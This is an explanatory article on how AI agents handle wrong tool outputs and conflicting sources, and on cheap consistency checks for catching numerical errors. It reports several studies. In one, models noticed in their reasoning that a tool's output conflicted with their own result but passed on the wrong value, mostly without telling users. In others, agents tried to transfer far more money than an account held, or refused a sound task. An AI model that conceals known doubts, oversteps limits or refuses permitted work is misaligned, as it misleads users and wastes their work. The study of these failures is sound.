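Under Bayes' rule, a model should give its prior a weight of 1. Guo and colleagues estimated weights between 0.92 and 1.09 for their models, much closer to 1 than the 0.20 to 0.65 that Kawada and Kellis found on arithmetic. In Guo and colleagues' study, a given hint shifted the log-odds of choosing the hinted option by about the same amount on average, whether the model had previously chosen that option in 10% of runs or 90%.

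The difference matters most for unlikely answers. With full weight on the prior, the dog's opinion raises Qwen's probability of choosing an option from 10% to about 55%. With a weight of 0.4, the same push would raise it to about 82%.

The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities a model gave each answer at the point where the answer would appear, and most of their models had done little reasoning by then. Guo and colleagues let the model reason at length, then counted its final answers over hundreds of runs. A model that works through the question again after reading a hint may rediscover its reasons for preferring another answer, which would give its prior more influence.

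The range of priors also differs. Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from options that the model chose in 10–90% of runs, while many of the wrong answers in the arithmetic tests were far less likely than that. Counting answers can't measure priors this small, because an option with a chance of one in 100,000 will almost certainly never appear in 500 runs, and neither will one with a chance of one in a billion. A weight of 1 for moderately likely options is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles absurd reports, where discounting the prior does the most damage.

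The kind of source probably explains less. Guo and colleagues put their hints in the user's message, and Kawada and Kellis found higher prior weights for users' messages than for tool outputs. But even the weights for users' messages were well below 1.

These models gave their priors full weight but still went wrong because they adjusted incorrectly for the hint. A hint from a predictor that is right 25% of the time should leave an option with a 10% prior at 10%, but Qwen's average adjustment would raise it to about 62%.

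### Judging which sources have authority

Outside experiments, documents rarely come with a reliability figure, so a model has to judge how reliable the source is. Schuster and colleagues found that models rank official sources above individuals, but that repetition can reverse the ranking. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that six widely used models favoured information from the user over information from a database, even when the user was wrong.

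Li and colleagues' finding seems to contradict that of Kumar and Chopra, whose models mostly trusted a source more than a user. But Li and colleagues tested older models, and their users supplied knowledge for the answer instead of merely saying they were pretty sure. Neither the database nor the user was labelled "verified". Li and colleagues propose a remedy that finds the conflicting sentences, assesses how credible each passage is, and adds the result to the question. This at least makes the model compare the two claims instead of favouring one channel.

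*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative websites, using 10,000 sites with known scores on PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. Given only the sites' names, the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, produced rankings that correlated with PageRank at up to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Showing the model text from each site usually made its rankings worse, perhaps because it gave weight to how well the text was written instead of who had published it.

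They then collected 120 yes-or-no questions on topics that attract misinformation, such as whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. For each question they found ten web pages from a deliberate mix of prominent and obscure sites. Qwen3-14B got 58.3% of the answers right when it read all ten pages and 76.7% when it read only the page from the site it had rated most authoritative. When it chose the page that seemed most relevant instead, it got 51.7%, barely better than guessing. The other four models also did best when they selected pages by authority.

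The test favors this method, because the researchers chose questions that obscure sites were likely to get wrong and made sure to include some of those sites. A gain of 18 percentage points on 120 questions is only 22 more correct answers. PageRank measures prominence, which is a rough guide to accuracy. Yao and colleagues point out that a specialist's blog may be more accurate on its subject than a famous site. Yahoo is very prominent, but its dividend figures are less reliable for London stocks than for American ones.

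Trust ratings helped much less in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026). Its software checks each claim in a model's answer against every retrieved document, tells the model where the documents disagree, and asks it to answer again. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.6% to 85.0%. When the researchers also had a model rate how trustworthy each document was, accuracy rose only to 85.2%.

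The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues used the top ten results from a Google search, which already favours prominent sites, so there were probably fewer bad sources to identify with the ratings. AuthorityBench includes such sources by design.

Neither method does much when a usually reliable source is wrong. Keeping only the most authoritative page may even make the error harder to notice, because the pages that might contradict it are removed. Adding more authoritative pages doesn't always help either. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the software flagged a disagreement between the documents, the model changed its answer, explaining that "multiple authoritative documents" described chewing gum as illegal.

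## What agents do when a tool returns a wrong value silently

Calculators and database queries are about as reliable as sources can be. They follow fixed rules and usually return an error message when something breaks, so an agent has good reason to believe output that looks normal. If a tool returns a wrong value without an error message, the agent has little to warn it of the mistake.

Nobody knows how often real tools fail this way. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that an automatic detector flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. But the detector also flagged 1.39% of responses in artificial workflows that contained no faults, so many of its flags may be false alarms. In another test it missed 21 of 27 errors inside plausible text, so it may also have missed real errors. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific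 tools, attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool, not just the tool.

### Broken calculators in 2024

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with calculator outputs they had corrupted by replacing a digit, changing the number's magnitude or reversing its sign. The models often copied the wrong output and invented a justification for it. GPT-3.5 got 46% of the problems right when it reasoned step by step, and 81% after the researchers added a warning that the tool could be wrong. GPT-4's score rose only from 86% to 89%.

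The models were better at spotting a wrong output than at replacing it with the right one. When half of the outputs were correct and GPT-4 only had to accept or reject each one, it judged at least 91% of them correctly. Models were more likely to reject an output if more of its characters had changed, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less. They may therefore miss decimal slips, which can multiply a figure by 100 while changing only a character or two. These models are now old, though, and each judged a single output rather than carrying out a longer task.

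### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 newer models that made their own tool calls. Their adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted error reached the final answer, counting only runs in which the tool delivered it. A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault, since tools are meant to supply what models don't know. The override rate is more informative because it covers only questions that the model answered correctly at least two times out of three without the tool.

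For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and planted three kinds of wrong answer. An agent asked to name the German chancellor might read "Olaf Scholz", a former chancellor; "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name; or "11", the answer to a different question. When the right answer was a number or a date, the invented value was absurd, such as the year 54543.

The sub-agent summarised scientific papers and novels. The researchers either replaced a true claim in its summary with a false one or added a false claim. One false claim was that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention.

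The agents wrote programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the code executor ran them. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the executor printed by a fixed factor, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The smaller factors were between 1.01 and 2, and the larger ones were between about 2 and 101.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
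| Web search | Plausible alternative | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

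Models adopted invented answers about three times as often as answers taken from other questions. One likely reason is that an invented name is still the right type of answer. A model can reject "11" as the name of a chancellor, but an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office after the model was trained.

The models had better reasons to change their answers than the override rate suggests. The researchers altered every search result that bore on the answer, so several websites appeared to agree, and a second search returned the same falsehood. But the models seem to have ignored whether the fact could have changed since their training. They abandoned correct answers in 54% of runs on facts that never change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth, and in 56% of runs on facts that change quickly.

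The code executor results are harder to excuse because the models could do the sums themselves. The four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the problems without a tool, yet they gave up between 49% and 60% of those correct answers when the tool returned a wrong value. Some of them did little better when the errors were larger. GPT-5.4-nano gave up 60% of its correct answers for the smaller errors and still gave up 55% for the larger ones, half of which were off by a factor of more than 11. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much better, giving up 7% for the smaller errors and none for the larger ones.

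Models resisted errors they could spot without finishing the calculation. Across all 14 models, the override rate was 51% when the wrong number kept its sign and 16% when the sign was reversed. It was 13% for addition and 58% for logarithms, which are harder to estimate roughly.

On more realistic tasks, the override rate was 21% for word problems with large numbers and 92% for questions about long documents that only a sub-agent had read. But the models got only 40% of those four-option document questions right on their own, so many of their "correct" answers were probably guesses. A model that hasn't read the document should also rely on the sub-agent's report over its own guess.

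### Larger and newer models

Yang's team also gave four larger models a web search tool on 90 of the questions. The override rates were 33% for Claude Sonnet 5, 35% for Grok 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. All four are below the 56% average for the main group, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, had an even lower rate of 21%. The samples are small, so Sonnet's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. The team didn't test these four models with the code executor.

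*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 167 cases from online shopping, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. Each model took over a task partway through, with a record of earlier tool calls. In one version of the record a value was right, in another the tool had plainly failed, and in a third the value was silently wrong. For example, a user who watches local football videos might be recorded as interested in "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned it.

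Claude Opus 4.8 completed 77% of tasks when the tool returned the right value, 51% when it plainly failed and 40% when it silently returned a wrong value. GPT-5.5 completed 72%, 53% and 36% in the same conditions. All ten models, including Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, did worst with silent errors, even though a visible failure gives an agent less information than a wrong value does.

Calling the tool again would never have returned the wrong value in these tests, but the models called it again in only about 9% of the runs with silent errors. A fixed workflow had made the earlier calls, and the models might have been more careful with their own.

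Numerical errors also misled a newer Claude model in Tao and Yin (2026), *When Tools Silently Lie*. They altered the outputs of data-analysis tools but left the original tables intact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97–100% of the numerical questions correctly with unaltered outputs and 68–85% with altered ones, depending on the software that ran the agent. With the same software, GPT-5.4-mini fell from similar levels to 32–62%.

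### Noticing an error and reporting it anyway

A model may detect a problem with a wrong value and still adopt it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that six models produced before giving a planted wrong answer. In the code executor runs, the reasoning of two Qwen models that show it in full referred to a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%.

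The figures for the GPT models were far lower, but their developer provides only summaries of their reasoning, which could leave such remarks out. The label "conflict" also covered complaints about formatting and rounding. The percentages come only from runs that ended in the wrong answer, so they don't show how often models notice errors in general.

Users rarely learned of the doubts. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a planted error warned the user about the tool. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave most of those warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. Users given a wrong number would be much better off if the model also told them it had calculated something different.

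The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told the agents to use the code executor to solve the problem, and an agent might reasonably have taken this to mean that it should submit the tool's answer. That wouldn't explain the missing warnings, since the agents could write whatever they liked before their final line.

Yang's team also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models, using only runs in which the model had accepted the tool's number. The classifier separated the tool's right outputs from its wrong ones almost perfectly. It might have relied on superficial clues, such as an unexpected minus sign, so this doesn't prove that the models had detected the errors, but it suggests that they had information they weren't using.

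In other cases, such as the half-missing revenue records, a model has little sign that anything is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues found that between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident false answer. They trace these answers to the moment the agent first accepted the bad data, before it had retried anything or strayed from the task.

### Prompts, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce adoption by adding one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the model to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge and the task's limits. "Verify" told it to make a substantially different check if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user. The table gives accuracy when the tool was right and the adoption rate when it was plausibly wrong.

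| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption rate | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption rate | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption rate | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

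For a source that is nearly always right, the accuracy rows matter most. In web search, the "compare" instruction lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points when the results were right and lowered adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points. Even if every prevented adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if at least 30% of search results were wrong. If the results were right 99.9% of the time, it would lose about 3,300 correct answers in every 100,000 and gain about eight.

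Nearly all of that drop in accuracy, however, came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average for the other five models barely changed, from 94.9% to 94.8%. Qwen received a planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with 381 under "verify", probably because it answered many questions from memory instead of searching.

"Verify" is the better choice overall because it did almost no harm when the tool was right. Its benefit varied a lot between models. With the code executor, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60% to 31% but made little or no difference to Gemma-4-31B or Muse.

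In the experiment, agents also couldn't get the right answer by running different code, because the software scaled every number by the same factor each time. To check a result, an agent had to do the calculation itself or test the tool on a problem whose answer it already knew. For example, with a factor of 1.5 and no change of sign, the tool would have returned 6 for 2 + 2.

Reliability labels only slightly reduced how often models adopted false search results, even though the researchers told the models to consider the labels. Models adopted 70.3% of false results labelled "low" reliability and 74.9% of those labelled "high", compared with 75.4% without labels. They still adopted 71.5% of those with a reliability score of 0.10. Source labels such as Reuters and Reddit also made little difference. The researchers labelled only false results, so it's unclear whether a "low" label would also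 make models reject true ones.

Further training gave disappointing results for web search:

- Training three models to prefer responses that resisted a false result lowered adoption by between 1 and 5 points, and accuracy with correct results by up to 2.
- Rewarding correct answers left accuracy almost unchanged, but lowered adoption in only one of the three models.
- Training on examples of successful runs backfired for GPT-OSS-20B. Its adoption rate rose by 12 points and its accuracy with correct results fell by 11.

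These training runs used only a few hundred examples or questions each, so they don't rule out success on a larger scale. The team also tried adjusting activations while the models were using the code executor. A small adjustment cut Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% without affecting its accuracy when the tool was right, but a larger one reduced that accuracy to 10%.

### Failures with and without an error message

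*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent errors with obvious failures. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways: the call timed out, the tool disappeared, the tool rejected a renamed input, or the tool silently returned a wrong value in the normal format. A wrong value might be a number off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

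Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a silent error. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. Some of the apparent detections of silent errors were therefore probably complaints the agents would have made anyway. If agents that miss an error still complain 26.8% of the time, the share that actually noticed a silent error is:

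(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

The same adjustment lowers the figure for failures with an error message only slightly, to 88%. Detection rates for the three kinds of visible failure were within one percentage point of each other, although the failures called for different responses. The agents apparently reacted more to the error message than to what the tool returned.

Across three model families, versions that reason before answering reported problems 9.3 points less often than versions that don't, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The lower reporting rate doesn't establish that reasoning makes models less observant, because Kraishan counted only what agents wrote. A model that noticed an error without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Yang's Qwen models did notice errors without mentioning them, and reasoning generally lowered their adoption rates.

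Silent errors also had little effect on the records that agents changed. Runs with a silent error ended with the same records as a normal run 60.4% of the time, while two normal runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. A wrong value that an agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing anything in the system, so someone who checked only the final records could miss the error.

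### Why asking for a check helped in some tests

Kraishan also asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The models reported 59.6% of silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. In contrast, Yang's "verify" instruction reduced adoption with all three tools.

Kraishan counted how often agents reported a problem, while Yang's team counted how often agents used the wrong value. The Qwen models Yang's team tested often noticed a conflict without any prompting, so an instruction could help such models by changing what they do after noticing a conflict, even if they notice no more errors than before. Kraishan tested the instruction on only two closely related models, and Yang's results suggest that some models don't respond to such instructions at all.

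The tasks probably matter more. A model can work out a logarithm and compare it with the tool's answer, but it has no expectation of how much fuel is in a simulated car or how many files are in a folder, so asking whether such a result is "what you expected" does little to help it find an error. Another reason, Kraishan suggests, is that his agents had to notice the error in the middle of a longer plan, while those of Sun and colleagues judged one output on request.

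A small experiment supports both explanations. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 easy mathematics problems and corrupted one tool output in each. Haiku got 72% right and Sonnet 82%. When the software responded to each solution by telling the model to check its work and submit again, both got every problem right. Haiku can therefore catch silent errors when it is made to check its work, at least on problems it can solve without the tool. Each model wrongly challenged a correct output on one problem in 31, but this didn't reduce accuracy.

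Offering a check was much less effective than requiring one. When the models could choose to call a separate checker, they did so in only 26 of 109 runs with a corrupted output, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

The models required to check also had an easier task than Yang's agents, because the corruption happened only once per problem. Repeating the calculation gave the right answer, and the model did this in 11 of the 55 runs with a required check. Tao and Yin similarly found that a second attempt helped even without an instruction to check, provided the tool had gone wrong only once.

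To help, a check must also change the final answer. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result in the shopping tasks as potentially unreliable and to consider verifying it before use. All three noticed more errors and called the tool again more often, but task completion rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Some models fetched the right value and then replaced it with an assumption.

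The agents in Tao and Yin's tests had a different problem. When the tool kept failing, they checked again, received another wrong result and reported it. In one example, a tool correctly gives the highest revenue as $450,000 but attributes it to the wrong store. The agent needs to look at the original row to find this error, because checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable amount would not reveal it.

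## Cheap consistency checks and what they catch

Checking a number is often much easier than working it out. Any correct answer has certain properties, such as the right last digit. A report that lacks one of them must be wrong, though it may still be wrong if it has them all. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong reports it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct reports it flags.

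Kawada and Kellis illustrate the last-digit check with 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of its inputs. Here 4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 is 7, so the answer must end in 7. The check would therefore catch a calculator that reports 138, but not one that reports 137.

The other common checks have gaps of the same kind:

| Check | A wrong report that fails | A wrong report that passes |
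|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 4 × 28 + 15 = 138 | 4 × 28 + 15 = 137 |
| Sign | 4 × 28 + 15 = −127 | Any wrong positive number |
| Order of magnitude | 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 | 7,000 × 60 = 410,000 |
| Units | The heaviest person on record weighed 635 grams | A bay lies 200 miles from a reef, when the distance is 200 kilometres |
| Totals | Three parties share all the votes with 40%, 35% and 35% | A correct sum of the rows in a file that has lost half its rows |
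| Order of dates | A company opened its first shop before its founder was born | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Type of answer | "11" as the name of a chancellor | The name of a former chancellor |
| Headline, table and text | The text describes a fall, but the table goes from 306 shops to 693 | The same wrong figure in all three |

A few checks catch every wrong answer. For example, anyone can substitute a proposed solution into a set of equations, and if every equation holds, the solution is right. Checking only the sign of an electric current catches far fewer errors, because any wrong value with the right sign passes.

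The checks also differ in how often they raise false alarms. The last-digit check never rejects a correct answer as long as the reader has the right inputs. Checks of magnitude and units usually depend on what the reader believes is possible, so they can reject something true.

### Why the catch rate depends on the error

If wrong answers are equally likely to end in any digit, the last-digit check catches 90% of them. An old bookkeeper's method called casting out nines replaces each number by the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left, and then does the same calculation with those digits. In the example, 28 becomes 10 and then 1, and 15 becomes 6. Since 4 × 1 + 6 is 10, which becomes 1, the correct answer must also reduce to 1. The true answer, 127, reduces to 1, but 137 reduces to 2, so this check catches the mistake that the last-digit check missed.

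The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. A wrong answer passes both checks only if it differs from the correct one by a multiple of 90, so together the checks catch about 99% of random errors.

A check that catches 99% of one source's errors may catch none of another's, because sources make different kinds of errors. A typical human slip, for example, isn't random. Someone might leave a zero off a round number, which doesn't change its digit sum or, usually, its last digit. Checking the digit sum and last digit would therefore miss the error in 7,000 × 60 = 42,000, where the answer is ten times too small. A rough estimate would catch it, because 7,000 × 10 is already 70,000.

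### A missing zero in a study of kitchen utensils

That multiplication comes from a 2024 *Chemosphere* study of flame retardants in black plastic household products. Manufacturers make some black plastic from old electronics, so the chemicals can end up in kitchenware. According to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, the researchers screened 203 products and found high levels of flame retardants in 17 of them.

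To put these levels in context, they estimated that a person might take in 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant, BDE-209, each day from cooking with contaminated utensils. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reference dose of 7,000 nanograms a day for each kilogram of body weight. They gave the dose for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day, which made the estimated intake look alarmingly close to it, but 60 × 7,000 is 420,000.

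The Los Angeles Times (2024) credits the discovery to Joe Schwarcz, who directs an office for public understanding of science at McGill University. In a post for the university, he wrote that the risk wouldn't be enough to make him throw out a black plastic utensil, although he agreed that such utensils shouldn't contain flame retardants. The journal published a correction on 15 December 2024, according to Toxic-Free Future (2024), the advocacy group where two of the three researchers worked.

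*Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) replaced a statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one that it "remains an order of magnitude lower". It also said that the error didn't affect the original paper's overall conclusion.

This is fair if the conclusion is that recycled plastic products contain flame retardants, since the multiplication doesn't affect the laboratory measurements. It is less fair to readers who had started replacing their spatulas because of the comparison with the reference dose, since the correction removed what was for them the most worrying number in the paper. The correction didn't prove the utensils safe, though. The estimate covers one chemical in one kind of product, and the EPA treats a reference dose as a point of comparison and doesn't claim that every dose below it is acceptable.

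The check also couldn't test the other number in the comparison, the exposure estimate, which was wrong too. Scientific American reported after the first correction that this estimate was "still correct", but in September 2025 a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025) reduced it to 7,900 nanograms a day, explaining that the team had misread a formula from an earlier study.

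| Version | Estimated intake, nanograms a day | Reference dose for a 60 kg adult | Intake as a share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| Second correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

The new estimate comes from 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, which is 7,897.5, so the arithmetic is right this time. But correct arithmetic doesn't show that these were the right numbers to multiply. To find the misread formula, a reader had to go back to the earlier study.

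Together, the two errors made the intake look 44 times larger, relative to the reference dose, than it now appears. The paper had also passed peer review, so experts can't be relied on to check a multiplication, even one that takes ten seconds. A model could have done the multiplication from the full comparison, but not from a news story that left out the numbers and said only that exposure was close to the EPA's limit.

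### Automatic checks on published statistics

Psychologists have run similar checks on thousands of papers. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which checks whether a reported average is possible. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it could be 3.48 but not 3.47.

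The test gets weaker as the number of people grows. With n people and averages given to two decimal places, only n of every 100 values are possible, so a randomly chosen wrong average has about a 1 − n/100 chance of failing. That chance is 75% for 25 people and 20% for 80. With 100 people or more, every value is possible and the test catches nothing. The same happens if 25 people each answer four questions and the paper reports the average of all 100 answers.

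Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles and found 71 that the test could check. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. The data confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine, and three needed extensive corrections. This suggests that most of the flags were justified, although researchers who share their data may not be typical. A flag doesn't show what went wrong. The average may be mistyped, or it may be correct and the stated number of people wrong because some of them skipped a question.

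Statcheck, a program that Michèle Nuijten and colleagues used in a large survey in 2016, recalculates p-values from the numbers that papers normally print next to them. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If a paper reports "t(28) = 1.70, p = .03", for example, statcheck calculates from the 28 and the 1.70 that p should be 0.10, so the result wasn't significant.

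Nuijten's team ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the articles with p-values it could read contained at least one that didn't match, and one in eight contained a mismatch that might have changed the conclusion. Only about a tenth of the individual p-values were inconsistent. As with newspapers, a large share of articles can contain errors even when most of the individual figures are right.

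The program became controversial later in 2016, when a member of the team posted its reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published research. The German Psychological Society objected that false alarms could damage researchers' reputations. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt pointed out that statcheck could flag correct results. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to compensate, and the adjusted values no longer match the printed statistics. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the p-value. In the example above, it would give a correct value of 0.05, which statcheck would flag unless the article mentioned a one-sided test.

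Nuijten and colleagues responded by comparing statcheck with manual checks of the same results. Statcheck caught between 85% and 100% of errors and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of correct results, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error. They also found too few adjusted p-values to explain the many inconsistencies.

Even the worst of these figures are good enough for checking psychology papers. If 100 of 1,000 p-values are wrong, a catch rate of 85% gives 85 correct flags, and a false alarm rate of 4% gives 36 false alarms. But if only one of the 1,000 were wrong, the check would raise about 40 false alarms and at most one correct flag, as with the test for a rare genetic condition.

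### Asking a model to find the errors

Iwamoto and colleagues tested whether language models can find errors like those *Nikkei* has corrected without looking anything up. They inserted such errors into 1,100 newspaper texts and left another 100 unchanged. GPT-5.4 identified 38.8% of the wrong words, and 78.7% of the words it flagged were wrong. If each altered text contained one wrong word, it wrongly flagged about one word for every ten texts. The researchers don't report how often it flagged texts without errors.

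The model detected some kinds of errors much better than others. In a parallel test on articles from the news site Wikinews, its F1 score was 70% for a wrong number of digits and 57% for wrong units, but only 37% for other wrong numbers and 34% for wrong dates. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right.

Errors of scale and unit are the most likely to be catastrophic, and they are also easy to notice with only rough knowledge. One altered article had the Japanese company SoftBank buying the chip designer ARM for 300 million yen instead of 3 trillion. A reader who doesn't know what ARM cost may still know that 300 million yen, about the price of a few houses, is far too little for a large technology company. But nobody could tell from general knowledge that a figure of 31% in an article about vaccine purchases should have been 24%.

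GPT-5.4's F1 score was only 16.9% on 147 real mistakes from *Nikkei*, compared with 52% on the artificial ones. The researchers suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge. Another likely reason is that *Nikkei*'s editors had removed the obvious mistakes before publication. A consistency check on a carefully edited source therefore has to find errors that people missed when making much the same checks, while the output of a price feed or a file-reading program may never have been read by a person.

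A large source can also contradict itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes one statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradict it. In one case, an article stated that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a dukedom in 1515, while a table elsewhere dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

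The system checked 700 randomly chosen facts and flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of these as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. About half of the flags were wrong, although the false alarm rate was only about 3%. The catch rate is unknown because nobody searched by hand for contradictions to the other 656 facts.

The 3.3% figure is a minimum for contradictions, not an error rate. One of two conflicting statements may well be correct, and an error on a point that Wikipedia mentions only once won't contradict anything else there. The reported rates by subject range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. Since an average can't be lower than every rate that goes into it, these are hard to reconcile with 3.3% overall unless other subjects have far lower rates or the figures count different things.

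In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, mostly from prominent articles, 55% involved numbers. In 42% of those, the numbers differed by just one, often because two articles gave neighbouring years. Most contradictions in Wikipedia probably matter little in practice.

On this collection, the best automatic system gave a contradicted fact a higher suspicion score than an uncontradicted one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system used GPT-4o, now an old model. Many of its false alarms involved different people with the same name, rounded numbers, translated titles, or statements that were true at different times.

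Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the software than with search engines and chatbots. The researchers deliberately chose articles with several contradictions, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary editing.

### False reports that pass and true ones that fail

A coherent fabrication passes every consistency check. Relotius's invented scenes and the EU directive with the wrong record-keeping period contained no contradictions. Passing a check should raise confidence only as much as the check could have lowered it. If an error would pass the check, as the misread utensil formula did, then passing is no evidence that the error is absent.

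Consistency checks can also reject true reports. A rule that prices can't be negative would have caught Yahoo's closing price of minus 4,331 for a London share. But it would also have rejected a correct price for American oil on 20 April 2020, when a futures contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel because traders were running out of places to store the oil.

Models wrongly go ahead with some tasks and wrongly stop on others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. In one version the model should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question because of a problem such as missing information or conflicting evidence. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

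In one task, an agent had to compare a user's heart rate with location and symptom records. Two location entries were about 7 kilometres and at most ten minutes apart, which implies a speed of at least 42 kilometres an hour. None of the models challenged this. Some explained it away with remarks such as "likely in transit". Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only the times, then reported that the records were "in full alignment". The researchers write that eleven models missed the problem, but a count of the models they name gives only ten.

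They correctly describe the movement as implausible for a pedestrian, but it would be ordinary for someone in a car, so "in transit" could have been right. The better criticism is that the models treated a possible explanation as established and didn't tell the user it was uncertain. Gemini's mistake is clearer, because it treated passing one check as passing all of them.

In another task, the record was sound. Its status was "disputed", but two other fields showed that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models worked this out. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, refused to continue.

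The researchers also tried telling three models to verify that each request was consistent and that no tool result contradicted it, and to refuse or ask a question otherwise. All three caught more problems and raised more false alarms:

| Model | Catch rate, before and after | False alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 75% | 5% → 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% → 67% | 8% → 10% |
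| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% → 93% | 19% → 41% |

This clearly improved Gemini's and DeepSeek's results in a test where half of the tasks had a problem. Claude was already cautious, and the share of pairs it handled correctly fell from 59% to 51%. Many of the problems were unclear instructions or missing tools, so the figures don't isolate how well models detect wrong data.

The models often went ahead despite having evidence of a problem. In tasks where the problem appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of the failures came after the model had received that output. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal bank account after reading that it held $4,825.33. The simulated bank blocked the transfers, but comparing the two amounts would have stopped the models from attempting them.

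### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis measured this gap between checking and acting more precisely. They gave twelve open-weight models logic puzzles, each a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution makes each letter true or false so that every condition is met. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

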